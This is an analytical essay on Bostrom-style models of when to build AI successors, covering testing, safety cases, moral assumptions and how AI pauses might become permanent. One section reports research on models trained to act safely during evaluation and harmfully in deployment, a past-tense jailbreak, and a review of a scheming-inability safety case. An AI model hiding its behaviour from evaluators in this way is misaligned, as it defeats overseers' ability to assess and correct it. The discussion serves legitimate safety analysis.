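In the models so far, people know the building risk and how it will fall. Bostrom also considers what they should do if they must estimate the risk by testing. When the system first exists, its true risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work lowers the risk on the same schedule as before, and researchers test the system each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. After each test, people use Bayes' rule to update their estimate of the risk from the result.

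The best plan in this model is a policy that specifies whether to launch or keep working for every possible series of results, rather than a single launch date. On the schedule in the table, this policy leads to a launch after 1.4 years on average if the initial risk was 1 percent, and after 8.9 years if it was 99 percent.

Testing can lead people to launch later or sooner. On the schedule above, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If the third stage goes twice as fast, testing instead shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Bostrom still counts this as an improvement, because people no longer spend years working on systems that were already fairly safe. The risks are so high because people in his model will die of old age if they don't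 launch. The tests are useful only if decision-makers act on the results.

A society with such a policy might wait a very long time if its systems kept failing, but it would be waiting because of those failures. Under the five-step argument, it should wait regardless of the test results.

Bostrom points out that the tests in the model can identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. A system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time, so each pass multiplies the odds that the system is the safer one by only 1.125. It would take 20 passes in a row to raise those odds tenfold.

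### From one in a million to one in a billion

A society that would lose only galaxies by waiting would need to measure much smaller risks. On the exponential curve, it should continue safety work until the risk is one in 500 million, so at some point it would have to judge whether the risk had fallen from one in a million to about one in a billion. With tests like Bostrom's, each pass would multiply the odds that the risk is the lower one by about 1.000001. Multiplying those odds by ten would take 2.3 million passes in a row.

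Computers could run 2.3 million trials, but a test shows how a system behaves during a test, and the danger lies in what successors might do once nobody can stop them. A flaw that appears only then would not show up in any number of trials. Current AI systems already pose a version of this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers trained models to behave safely during evaluation and harmfully when they detected signs of real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues mathematically that no test based only on inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk from a model whose behaviour depends on hidden conditions that are rare in testing but common in use.

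Tests miss problems even when models aren't deceptive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that current methods don't reliably assess what AI models can do or how they tend to behave. In one of its examples, researchers got past a model's safety training simply by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

Engineers in other fields don't rely on tests alone. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the case for an aircraft's safety. Similarly, people might become confident in AI successors by understanding how the successors' minds work, which is what research on the internal mechanisms of AI models hopes to make possible. But that confidence would then depend on whether the researchers had reasoned correctly instead of on test results.

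Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why that matters so much when the reported risk is tiny. A report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability people should act on is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

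In one example, the reported risk of catastrophe is one in a billion, but the argument behind that figure has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the true risk about a thousand times the reported one.

For AI successors, one in a thousand seems too low for the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. That chance might be the 10 percent that people faced at the start. The second term is then 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. If further research lowered the reported risk from one in a million to one in a billion, the overall risk would fall by only about 1 percent. That reduction of nearly one in a million would still be worth almost 5,000 years of delay if the only loss from waiting were galaxies. But making sure that the argument was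 right could reduce the risk by about a hundred times as much.

The best way to do that is to find a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, both fail only once in a million cases, and the second term falls to one in 10 million. Ord and colleagues therefore reject the objection that the chance of error makes the situation hopeless. They think people can accept a remaining chance of error if it is small enough relative to the stakes. It is harder to say what counts as small enough when the stakes are astronomical, and independent arguments may be difficult to find if the same researchers, trained in the same theories, produce all of them.

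The chance of a flaw may also be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if every paper received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get, and retractions catch only some of the serious errors. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests that the chance of error in the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is something like one in 10 or one in 100. If the argument for the safety of AI successors had a one in 10 chance of being wrong, and the risk were 10 percent if it was wrong, the true risk would be at least 1 percent, however small the reported figure was.

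### What safety cases show

AI developers have started to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025, arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outsiders, who worked on it for about one day a week over three months. They praised the safety case for its unusually explicit reasoning but found several weaknesses.

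One of DeepMind's premises was that an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The reviewers replied that ordinary mistakes have caused severe harm without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. The reviewers also noted that the safety case depends heavily on tests of the model's behaviour, so it shares the limits of those tests.

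Adding up the doubts in a safety case can show how hard it would be to establish a risk as low as one in a billion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of an argument about cyberattacks. This part is meant to show that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. It has seven components, all of which must hold, so to be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, the developer has to be about 99.3 percent confident in each component. By the same arithmetic, reducing the overall doubt to one in a million would require a doubt of no more than about one in 7 million per component, and reducing it to one in a billion would require one in 7 billion.

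Barrett and colleagues leave open whether anyone will find practical ways to reach the confidence needed for catastrophic harms. They also point out that every component added to the argument lowers its score, so a more thorough safety case tends to score lower. A society that tracked its progress by these scores could see them fall while its AI successors were becoming safer.

### Stopping when the error exceeds the gain

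At a background risk of 0.1 percent, people should build once another year would lower the building risk by less than about 0.1 percentage points. If their estimates of the building risk could be wrong by several points, they can't apply this rule by comparing measurements from one year to the next. They still have to decide, because waiting has dangers of its own. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the same point about risk assessment in general. The available probabilities are often imprecise and contested, but people have to work with them whenever doing nothing is just one of the options.

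British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Those responsible may stop when the effort of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues recommend this principle for AI, partly because even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would otherwise appear infinitely serious. If the effort costs only money, the principle doesn't help much, since hardly any sum is disproportionate to an astronomical loss. But the main drawback of waiting is the risk of losing the same future that the safety work protects, so the size of that future cancels out and the risk from waiting can be compared with the risk that the work removes.

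For the same reason, "grossly" is a bad guide here. If people kept waiting until the danger of another year was ten times its benefit, then on the exponential curve, with a background risk of 0.1 percent, they would wait 46 years instead of 23, and their chance of success would fall from 96.7 to 95.4 percent. Their extra caution about the building risk would increase their overall existential risk. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the most dangerous systems may always need the maximum effort to make them safe. A society could accept that and still stop waiting, since it can put the maximum effort into every year without adding more years.

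A more workable rule would depend on something people can observe, such as whether anyone is still finding serious flaws. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the planned successors have a fatal flaw. If the flaw exists, independent teams have a one in four chance of finding it in each year of searching, and they can fix it once they find it. Each year without a discovery makes a flaw less likely. At a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, people should build after 12 such years, when the probability of a flaw has fallen to about 0.35 percent. To estimate that decline, people need only a rough idea of how good the searches are.

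The rule is only as reliable as that rough idea. Suppose no available method can detect half of the possible flaws, such as behaviour that appears only after launch. Years without a discovery then provide no evidence about those flaws, and the building risk levels off at a little over 5 percent. People should now stop waiting after 10 years instead of 12, because there are fewer flaws they can find. After that, they would have good reason to keep waiting only if they expected a better method. It would be worth waiting up to about 54 years for a method that was certain to expose all the hidden flaws, even if the building risk didn't fall at all until it arrived.

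## The moral assumptions behind very long delays

Astronomers can estimate how many galaxies a delay puts out of reach, but not how much those galaxies matter compared with the people who will die next year. The simple model assumes the total view to answer that question. Someone who cares only about people alive today can start from the same risk from building AI successors and conclude that even a one-year delay is too long.

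Critics of a long pause in AI development have picked out four assumptions behind Bostrom's 10-million-year figure:

- Value grows in proportion to resources, so two equal galaxies are worth twice as much as one.
- Well-being counts equally whenever it occurs.
- Existing people are replaceable, so it is no worse if they die and equally happy people take their place.
- A civilisation that expands after a long delay would be as good as one that expands soon.

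The critics find none of these assumptions overwhelmingly plausible. Dropping one can enormously change how much delay a given reduction in risk would justify, though the change does not always favour building sooner.

### Whether twice the galaxies means twice the value

If each galaxy can support the same number of good lives, the total view implies that value is proportional to the number of galaxies. But a person might doubt that a billion galaxies full of good lives are a billion times better than one, perhaps because each additional galaxy adds little that is new.

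People who reject the assumption that value is proportional to resources have even less reason to hurry. If value grows only with the tenth root of resources, losing 1 percent of the galaxies loses about 0.1 percent of the value. The cosmic loss rate c then drops from one in 5 billion a year to one in 50 billion, and cutting the risk of building by one percentage point justifies a delay of about 500 million years instead of 50 million. If value has a ceiling and a single galaxy gets halfway to it, c falls to about one in 10^20 a year.

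They also have more reason not to risk what they already have. On the tenth-root view, one settled galaxy is worth about 9 percent as much as 20 billion of them. If humanity could settle the Milky Way without AI successors, building them would risk a substantial part of the value of the best possible future.

Diminishing value helps the case for speed only indirectly, by reducing the far future's moral weight so that the interests of people alive now can be more than negligible in comparison.

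### Whether later lives count for less

Governments routinely give less weight to benefits that arrive later. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) puts US and UK discount rates at roughly 2 to 4 percent a year, and suggests that people who care about the long term would generally choose less than 1 percent.

There can be good practical reasons for discounting, such as the chance that nobody will be around to enjoy the benefit. The simple model already covers that chance with the background risk h. What remains is pure time preference, which means caring less about something merely because it happens later. If ρ is the yearly rate of pure time preference, waiting is worthwhile only while

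p′/p > h + c + ρ.

At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, it is worth waiting about one year to cut the risk from building AI successors by one percentage point. In Binder's example, a discount rate of 3 percent raises the risk at which people should build them from 1 percent to 24 percent.

The objection to pure time preference is that a person's suffering or happiness is just as real if it comes later. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, one death today would outweigh 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Discounting also removes the astronomical stakes. Even at close to the speed of light, a ship would need billions of years to get to most of the reachable galaxies, so at any ordinary discount rate, what happens there counts for practically nothing.

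### Whether existing people are replaceable

About 170,000 people die every day by Bostrom's figure, or 62 million a year. AI successors might have cured many of these people. On the total view, their deaths count, but so do all the lives that a catastrophe would prevent. With room for 10^16 future lives on Earth alone, cutting the risk of catastrophe from building successors by one in a million saves 10 billion lives in expectation, as many as die in 160 years at the present rate.

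Critics argue that the total view treats people as interchangeable. On that view, nothing would be lost if everyone now alive died painlessly and an equally good civilisation immediately took over. Many people would think that something terrible had happened, and that we owe more to people who already exist than to those who might.

Such a person can still give some weight to future generations. Suppose the benefits that people alive now would get from successors make up a share s of everything at stake, and that these people die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives them 40 more years on average. The first year of delay then loses 2.5 percent of s, and each later year loses a little less. If the risk from building successors is already low, cutting it by one percentage point is worth about four years of delay when s is 10 percent, and about 28 years when s is 2 percent.

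However, the present generation's loss from delay can never exceed s, because each person can die only once. If s is below 1 percent, cutting risk by one percentage point is worth more than everything successors could do for the present generation. Only cosmic expansion and background risk would then limit the wait. Extra concern for existing people shortens the wait greatly above a certain strength but has little effect below it.

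### Whether a late civilisation would be as good

Critics also doubt that our descendants a million years from now would build a civilisation that we would value as much as one built soon. If millennia of cultural and biological change make no difference, they argue, there is less reason to worry about giving AI the right values. And if human values are fragile, a society could lose them during a long wait even without AI.

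The model can allow for this through q, the quality of the civilisation that eventually expands. Suppose society has a 10 percent chance every thousand years of adopting values that would make the future worthless. The yearly loss is then about one part in 9,500, more than 500,000 times the cosmic loss rate. At that rate, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth about 95 years of delay.

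But values may also improve. A society that had waited through the last three centuries would have abolished legal slavery in the meantime. Some philosophers propose a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe and then take its time over moral questions before doing anything irreversible. If q rises during the wait, its yearly percentage increase adds to the gain from safety work, and the wait should be longer. It isn't obvious whether waiting would raise or lower q. On the total view, a change in values is a loss only if it reduces well-being, even if people today would dislike it.

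The next table compares the four changes for a society with a low building risk and no background risk.

| Change to the total view | Yearly loss from delay | Delay worth a cut of 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
| Value grows with the tenth root of resources | 1 in 50 billion | 500 million years |
| Pure time preference of 1 percent a year | 1 in 100 | 1 year |
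| People alive now have a tenth of the total weight | 1 in 400 at first | 4 years |
| A 10 percent chance per thousand years of worthless values | 1 in 9,500 | 95 years |

### Counting only people alive today

The purest person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom analyzes what would be best for them, starting with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it.

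He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence perfected medicine, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, for the rest of their lives. They would then live another 1,400 years on average. If r is the risk that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives a longer expected life whenever

(1 − r) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. A smaller medical benefit lowers the limit. If life expectancy rose only from 40 to 60 years, people should accept a risk of up to 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

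The 97 percent figure answers the question "now or never?", and people who can wait for a safer launch should be much more careful. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, here 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. If safety work reduces the risk at a constant rate k, the expected number of remaining years is highest when people launch at

r = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

This is the earlier rule for successors that reduce the background danger without ending it, with each person's own chance of dying in place of humanity's chance of catastrophe. Starting from a risk of r(0), people reach that level after

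t* = (1/k) ln[ r(0)(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁) ].

People should launch at once if the risk is already at or below the launch level. When safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, k is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and the launch level is about 19 percent. People facing a 10 percent risk should therefore build immediately. At 20 percent they should wait 0.7 years, and at 50 percent 9.4 years.

Even in this model, never launching is sometimes the best choice. If the risk is 99 percent and safety work achieves nothing, launching gives people an average of 14 more years of life, compared with 40 if they don't launch. But if safety work cut the risk by even a tenth of a percent a year, the best choice would be to launch after 58 years, when the risk would still be 93 percent. By then, more than three-quarters of the people alive at the start would be dead, and launching would be a desperate gamble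 for the rest.

### How sturdy the person-affecting result is

Bostrom finds that discounting later years of life by 3 percent a year lengthens the wait from 0.7 to 2.6 years at a starting risk of 20 percent. On the total view, discounting shortens it. Here, discounting mainly reduces the value of the centuries of extra life to be gained from launching, while the next few decades keep most of their value. If life after the launch would be much better, and not just longer, discounting favours launching sooner.

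A better life after the launch shortens the wait only up to a point. With the same discount rate and the same safety progress, people should still wait at any risk above 34 percent, however good that life would be. Once the benefit is large enough, increasing it further doesn't change the best way to get it. This is also why the size of the future didn't affect the result in the simple model.

Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Accounting for this risk aversion, at a level typical in health economics, lowers the 97 percent limit to about 93 percent.

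The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off would mean launching earlier. The opposite follows if years beyond about 70 add little to a life, because the young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old would have little to gain from a successful one. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

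The most important assumption may be that nothing except superintelligence will greatly extend life. If ordinary medicine cut the death rate by 90 percent, then under the formula, people facing a 10 percent risk should wait 17 years instead of launching at once. Bostrom examines a large fall in mortality, but critics complain that he treats it as a side case and never estimates how likely it is.

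Critics object mainly to the person-affecting view itself. If everyone became infertile today but lived happily until they died, practically any politician would call it a catastrophe, yet in this model nobody would lose anything. One critic compares the view to the attitude of someone who would kill anyone in their way to avoid dying. Others point out that counting life-years leaves out some of existing people's wishes, such as the wish for humanity to continue.

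In reply, Bostrom said he doesn't claim the stance is correct and wouldn't endorse it all things considered. He sees it as one component of a more plausible view, and thinks philosophers should work out what such components imply. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they were neutral between all possible future people. That seems true of their budgets, but it is a poor reason to think they should behave that way. He expects the effects of family ties to roughly cancel out, since some people would want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and others would want to hurry for their parents'.

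The desire for humanity to continue has no such counterweight, and a modest degree of it changes the result considerably. Suppose existing people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for later generations. At a starting risk of 10 percent, they could wait 6.6 years instead of launching at once, which would halve the risk. At a starting risk of 50 percent, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and launch at a risk of 6 percent instead of 19 percent.

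### How an economist sets the limit

Economists usually measure well-being by consumption, which leads them to different limits. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop, given that this progress may bring both faster growth and extinction. An earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), gives detailed results.

In the simplest model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year of use. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is 10 times the risk. In the US today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on γ, which measures how steeply the value of extra consumption falls as people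 get richer.

If γ is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a one-in-three accumulated risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it has to grow only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and brings a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio of growth to risk is only 5, and people should never switch the AI on. Jones says both risk figures are made up for illustration.

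In a second model, which is closer to the choice about successors, society decides once whether to adopt AI and accept a one-time risk of extinction. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption in the model grows by 2 percent a year and people live to 100.

| γ | Growth of 10 percent a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10 percent, and lives of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
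| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

When γ is 2 or 3, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small existential risk. Longer life justifies a much larger one because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units".

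Concern for the far future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, reducing the discount rate almost to zero lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't extend life. If AI doubles the length of life, the acceptable risk rises from about 30 to 91 percent. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives mean a larger population in every later generation, and a planner who barely discounts gives those generations a lot of weight. This is the total view's case against never building, except that the extra people come from longer lives rather than from settling other galaxies. It isn't a case against building later, since the model leaves out safety research. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can't go any lower.

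Houlden adds this possibility, along with some economic growth while the AI is off. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year makes AI less necessary, and in one case shortens the best period for using it from 37 years to 15. Houlden then tests a six-month pause, assuming that AI would bring 30 percent growth and that the pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause can raise the discounted value of the future by up to 3.27 percent or lower it by around 0.4 percent. It helps only if γ is fairly low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. Houlden also calculated ideal pause lengths, but reported in 2025 that the code had contained an error and that some pauses are worthwhile once it is corrected.

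The person-affecting and economic models treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since either way each person has a one in ten chance of dying. Many people would reject this. Taken literally, the 97 percent limit would allow a launch that was sure to kill 97 people in every hundred and give the rest 1,400 years of life. On the total view, a chance that everyone dies is very different from the certain death of the same share of the population, because survivors can rebuild and have descendants.

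### Tiny chances of enormous value

The total view also has implausible implications when probabilities are small. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster could support 10^38 lives per century. Counting just one century, a cut in risk of one in 10^28 would save 10 billion lives in expectation. That is more than the number of people now alive, so a planner who maximised expected value would let all of them die to achieve that cut.

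Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism. A fanatical theory holds that, however good a guaranteed outcome is, a tiny chance of something sufficiently better is preferable. Fanaticism is involved when a tiny cut in risk is weighed against an ordinary, certain loss, such as a year without a cure for cancer. The comparison between the risk of building and cosmic expansion doesn't involve it, because both sides are small fractions of the same enormous value.

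Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown how hard it is to avoid favoring tiny chances of enormous gains. Suppose a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten times as long but is 0.1 percent less likely to work. That seems an excellent trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting any extra life at all is about 2 in 10^22. A theory that approves every trade is reckless, but one that refuses any of them is timid, because it turns down a vastly longer life to avoid a slight increase in risk. The only other option is to deny that the final ticket must be better than the first if each ticket is better than the one before it.

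For a society deciding when to build, a timid theory acts much like a ceiling on value. It reduces the reward for reaching more galaxies, which removes a reason to hurry. A reckless theory could support almost anything. Suppose there is one chance in 10 billion that, because of some unknown physics, only those who build this century can win a prize 10^30 times larger than the reachable universe. Then a reckless planner should build this century, even at considerable risk. A reckless theory doesn't especially favor waiting, because someone can always imagine an equally unlikely prize that would be lost by waiting.

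Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism because he finds the consequences of rejecting it harder to accept. One way to reject it is to hold that the total value of the universe has an upper limit. The value of an extra galaxy would then depend on how much value already exists, so people deciding about AI might need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

### Ignoring small cuts in risk

A simpler proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. Suppose a society disregards any cut in building risk smaller than one in a million. The wait would eventually end, but the date would depend on how often people decide whether to keep waiting. The table uses the earlier example, in which a 10 percent risk halves every century.

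| How often people decide | When they stop waiting | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | At once | 10 percent |
| Every day | After 92 years | 5.3 percent |
| Every year | After 940 years | 1 in 6,900 |
| Every century | After 1,600 years | 1 in 660,000 |

No single hour of safety work lowers the risk by as much as one in a million, so people who decide hour by hour skip all of it and accept the full 10 percent risk, even though the hours together would remove almost all of that risk. This is the reverse of the mistake in the five-step argument, which adds together worthwhile steps without accounting for where they lead.

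The obvious fix is to apply the threshold to whole plans. People would ignore further safety work only when all of it together could lower the risk by less than one in a million, which in this example happens after about 1,660 years. The loss of galaxies from waiting would still count then because, though small, it is practically certain. Waiting would have no recognised benefit to offset that loss, so they should build.

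That gives a definite stopping rule, but the threshold is as hard to justify as it was for people who settle for a good enough date. The rule also can't protect present people from sacrifices for larger gains in safety. Anyone who thinks present people deserve that protection has to give them extra weight directly.

### Choosing a date without choosing a theory

A person may find both the total view and the person-affecting view partly convincing. They could weight the value each theory assigns to an outcome by the probability that the theory is correct. But this method can lead to fanaticism about moral theories too. If 10^16 or more lives count under the total view and 8 billion count under the person-affecting view, the total view will determine almost every decision even if it has only a 1 percent chance of being right.

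Another way is to give each view a weight that doesn't grow with the size of the stakes under that view. Bostrom's person-affecting model and Binder's rule can illustrate how this might work. In this example, the risk from building AI starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, with a background risk of 0.1 percent. We can score each building date under each view as a percentage of the best possible result under that view, then take a weighted average.

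| Weight on the total view | Best wait | Risk when people build |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 years | 19 percent |
| 10 percent | 1.3 years | 17 percent |
| 50 percent | 5.8 years | 11 percent |
| 90 percent | 19 years | 2.6 percent |
| 100 percent | 29 years | 0.9 percent |

With equal weights, the date hardly depends on the background risk. If that risk were zero, the best wait under the total view alone would be about 175 years, but the compromise wait would rise only from 5.8 years to 6. The deaths of existing people outweigh the benefits of further delay long before cosmic losses matter. A society would need to be very confident in the total view to wait for centuries. These dates depend on scoring by percentages, and a different scale would give different ones.

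A compromise between the two views is also possible. Bostrom mentions a moral parliament, in which each theory has seats in proportion to its plausibility. Delegates who care about present people want fewer deaths, and delegates who hold the total view want more time, so both could vote for research on ageing. If that research cut the death rate by 90%, the best wait for present people in this example would rise from 0.7 years to about 24, close to the 29 years that are best on the total view.

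## How a temporary halt could become permanent

A society can agree today to build AI successors in 24 years, but the people in charge then will make the decision again, and they may prefer to wait. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent. Society would then gradually give up building AI successors for good, even if nobody had ever thought this was the best outcome.

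A temporary halt can become permanent only if ending it becomes less and less likely. If the yearly chance of ending stayed constant, even a halt that was hard to end would be certain to end eventually. Suppose instead that the yearly chance starts at 5 percent and halves every ten years. The chances for all future years then add up to about 0.72, so the probability that the halt never ends is e^(−0.72), or 49 percent.

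| Time for the yearly chance of ending to halve | Probability that the halt never ends |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 49 percent |
| 20 years | 24 percent |
| 50 years | 2.7 percent |
| 100 years | 0.07 percent |

A society that faces a 10 percent risk from building can accept at most a 10 percent chance of never building. This kind of halt can therefore be worthwhile for it only if the yearly chance that the halt ends takes more than about 32 years to fall by half.

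### Postponing when the date arrives

Decision-makers who care too much about the present could postpone a launch forever. Bostrom describes a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water and then balks at the edge. An ordinary discount rate could explain this only if it were something like 50 percent a minute. People often discount the future far more steeply over short delays than over long ones, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. A government with this habit could set a launch date in good faith, postpone the launch when that date arrived, and do the same on the next date.

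Suppose the benefits of building are worth 100 and arrive after the launch year, each year of delay reduces them by 1, and danger and blame in the launch year count as −10. A government that gives full weight to the current year and half weight to all later years values building today at −10 + 50 = 40. It values building next year at half of (99 − 10), or 44.5, so it postpones. A year later, waiting is again worth 4.5 more than building, so it postpones again. If this continues, it never builds, an outcome it values at 0, far below the 40 it assigned to building today.

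After 80 years of postponement, the benefits have shrunk to 20. At half weight, they only just cover the immediate cost. From then on, the government would rather never build than build today, although it still intends to build next year.

A government that foresaw its own behaviour would do better. Building after n years is worth 45 − n/2 to it today, so it would build now if it otherwise expected to wait more than ten years.

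In Bostrom's second mechanism, which requires no such inconsistency, the people with influence over the launch are never very old or very sick, so they may always have a personal interest in waiting for decades. By the time those decades have passed, others with their own reasons to delay will have replaced them.

His model for existing people gives an idea of how much delay this adds. Suppose officials are 50 years old, with a yearly death rate of 0.4 percent that doubles every eight years. Launching now has a 50 percent risk of failure, and safety work removes a hundredth of the remaining risk each year. If a successful launch would give them 1,400 more years on average, their best plan is to launch in about ten years, when they are 60 and waiting has become more dangerous for them. But if the people in office are always 50, the launch comes only after about 76 years.

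That delay is long, but it ends once the risk falls low enough to be acceptable even to healthy 50-year-olds. It becomes endless if each new group of officials expects the same safety progress as the last and the progress never comes. The risk then stays at 50 percent, and officials who believe it is about to fall will always choose to wait.

### Conditions that nobody can meet

Governments can also stop a technology without banning it. Nuclear power is legal in the United States, but capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening their requirements. For AI successors, the equivalent would be a rule requiring developers to prove their systems safe.

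Critics of a long pause doubt that anyone could meet the safety standard for ending it within decades, or perhaps even centuries. The limits of testing support this doubt, at least if the standard is strict. If safety work can't reduce the risk from building AI successors below 2 percent, a rule that requires 1 percent is a permanent ban, even if its drafters intended a temporary halt.

A halt also becomes harder to end if computers keep improving while it lasts. The price of computation has historically halved every two to three years. If that trend continued during the halt, the same budget would buy about 1,000 times as much computing power after 25 years. Ending the halt could then produce a sudden jump in capability, which would be more dangerous than gradual progress because people would have had no experience with the systems in between. Governments might foresee this danger and extend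 the halt again.

Their fear would be reasonable, but it wouldn't usually justify the extension. Suppose the jump adds 0.2 percentage points a year to a building risk of 10 percent, and safety work doesn't offset it. After 20 years the risk is 14 percent, so ending the halt looks worse than it did at the start. But waiting another year would raise the risk to 14.2 percent, which is a reason to end the halt sooner. The best response may be to end it in stages. If the government doubled the permitted amount of computing power every year while hardware kept improving at the same pace as before, a 1,000-fold backlog would take about 17 years to clear.

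Bostrom also mentions the opposite failure, in which a halt lasts only until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware and nobody can control them. Continued hardware progress therefore makes a halt more frightening to end and harder to enforce.

The group of people who support a halt can also change. A halt meant to allow time for safety research might gain the backing of people who fear for their jobs or prefer the world as it is, and progress on safety would give them no reason to support lifting it. Meanwhile, companies that would have lobbied to resume development may have moved into other businesses. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is less likely to last too long if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it grows out of a mass movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence.

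### Rivals and a single authority

Bostrom expects competition to prevent most of this. One government may postpone forever, but it can't make its rivals do the same. Suppose each party able to build AI successors has a 2 percent chance of abandoning the halt in any year. A single authority would have a 13 percent chance of maintaining the halt for a century. Ten parties deciding independently would have about a one in 600 million chance of all maintaining it that long, and their halt would last five or six years on average.

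Competition is a poor safeguard against a permanent halt, though, because it ends the halt whether or not building has become safe. The party least worried about the risks also tends to launch first.

How much competition remains depends on the kind of halt. The mildest kind Bostrom considers is a pause in which a leading developer uses some of its lead for extra safety work. The pause ends when a competitor catches up, unless that competitor also agrees to stop. Current leads are so short that it might last only months. A national moratorium can last longer, though other countries may continue development. A tightly enforced global prohibition stops development everywhere, and Bostrom considers it the arrangement most likely to lead to permanent relinquishment. An international body with broad discretion over timing could postpone the decision every year, with no rival pressuring it to proceed.

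Critics of a long pause question whether there could be an international body able to enforce it. Governments have a strong common interest in stopping tax havens but have never managed it, because a country gains so much by not cooperating. A country that ignored a ban on AI could gain far more. These critics conclude that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state. Others reply that global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or obey them. If so, a halt is much more likely to collapse than to become permanent.

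### What happened to earlier halts

In 2023, one critic of long pauses estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no predictable end. He supported the estimate with earlier moratoriums, some of which ended quickly while others became lasting bans.

Some temporary halts on research have been short. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The next year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that allowed most of the work to resume. In 2014 the US government stopped funding gain-of-function research that might make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous. It lifted that pause in 2017, after adopting a process for reviewing such experiments. The US Food and Drug Administration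 also imposed a short, partial halt on genetic screening in 2013.

In Germany, by contrast, a temporary halt did become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government shut down the country's oldest reactors for three months. That summer parliament voted to close all nuclear plants by 2022, and the last ones shut in 2023. But the pause hardly became permanent by itself. The accident gave a large, well-organised movement the closure it had wanted for decades. An earlier government had already legislated a phase-out, and the government in office had postponed it only the year before.

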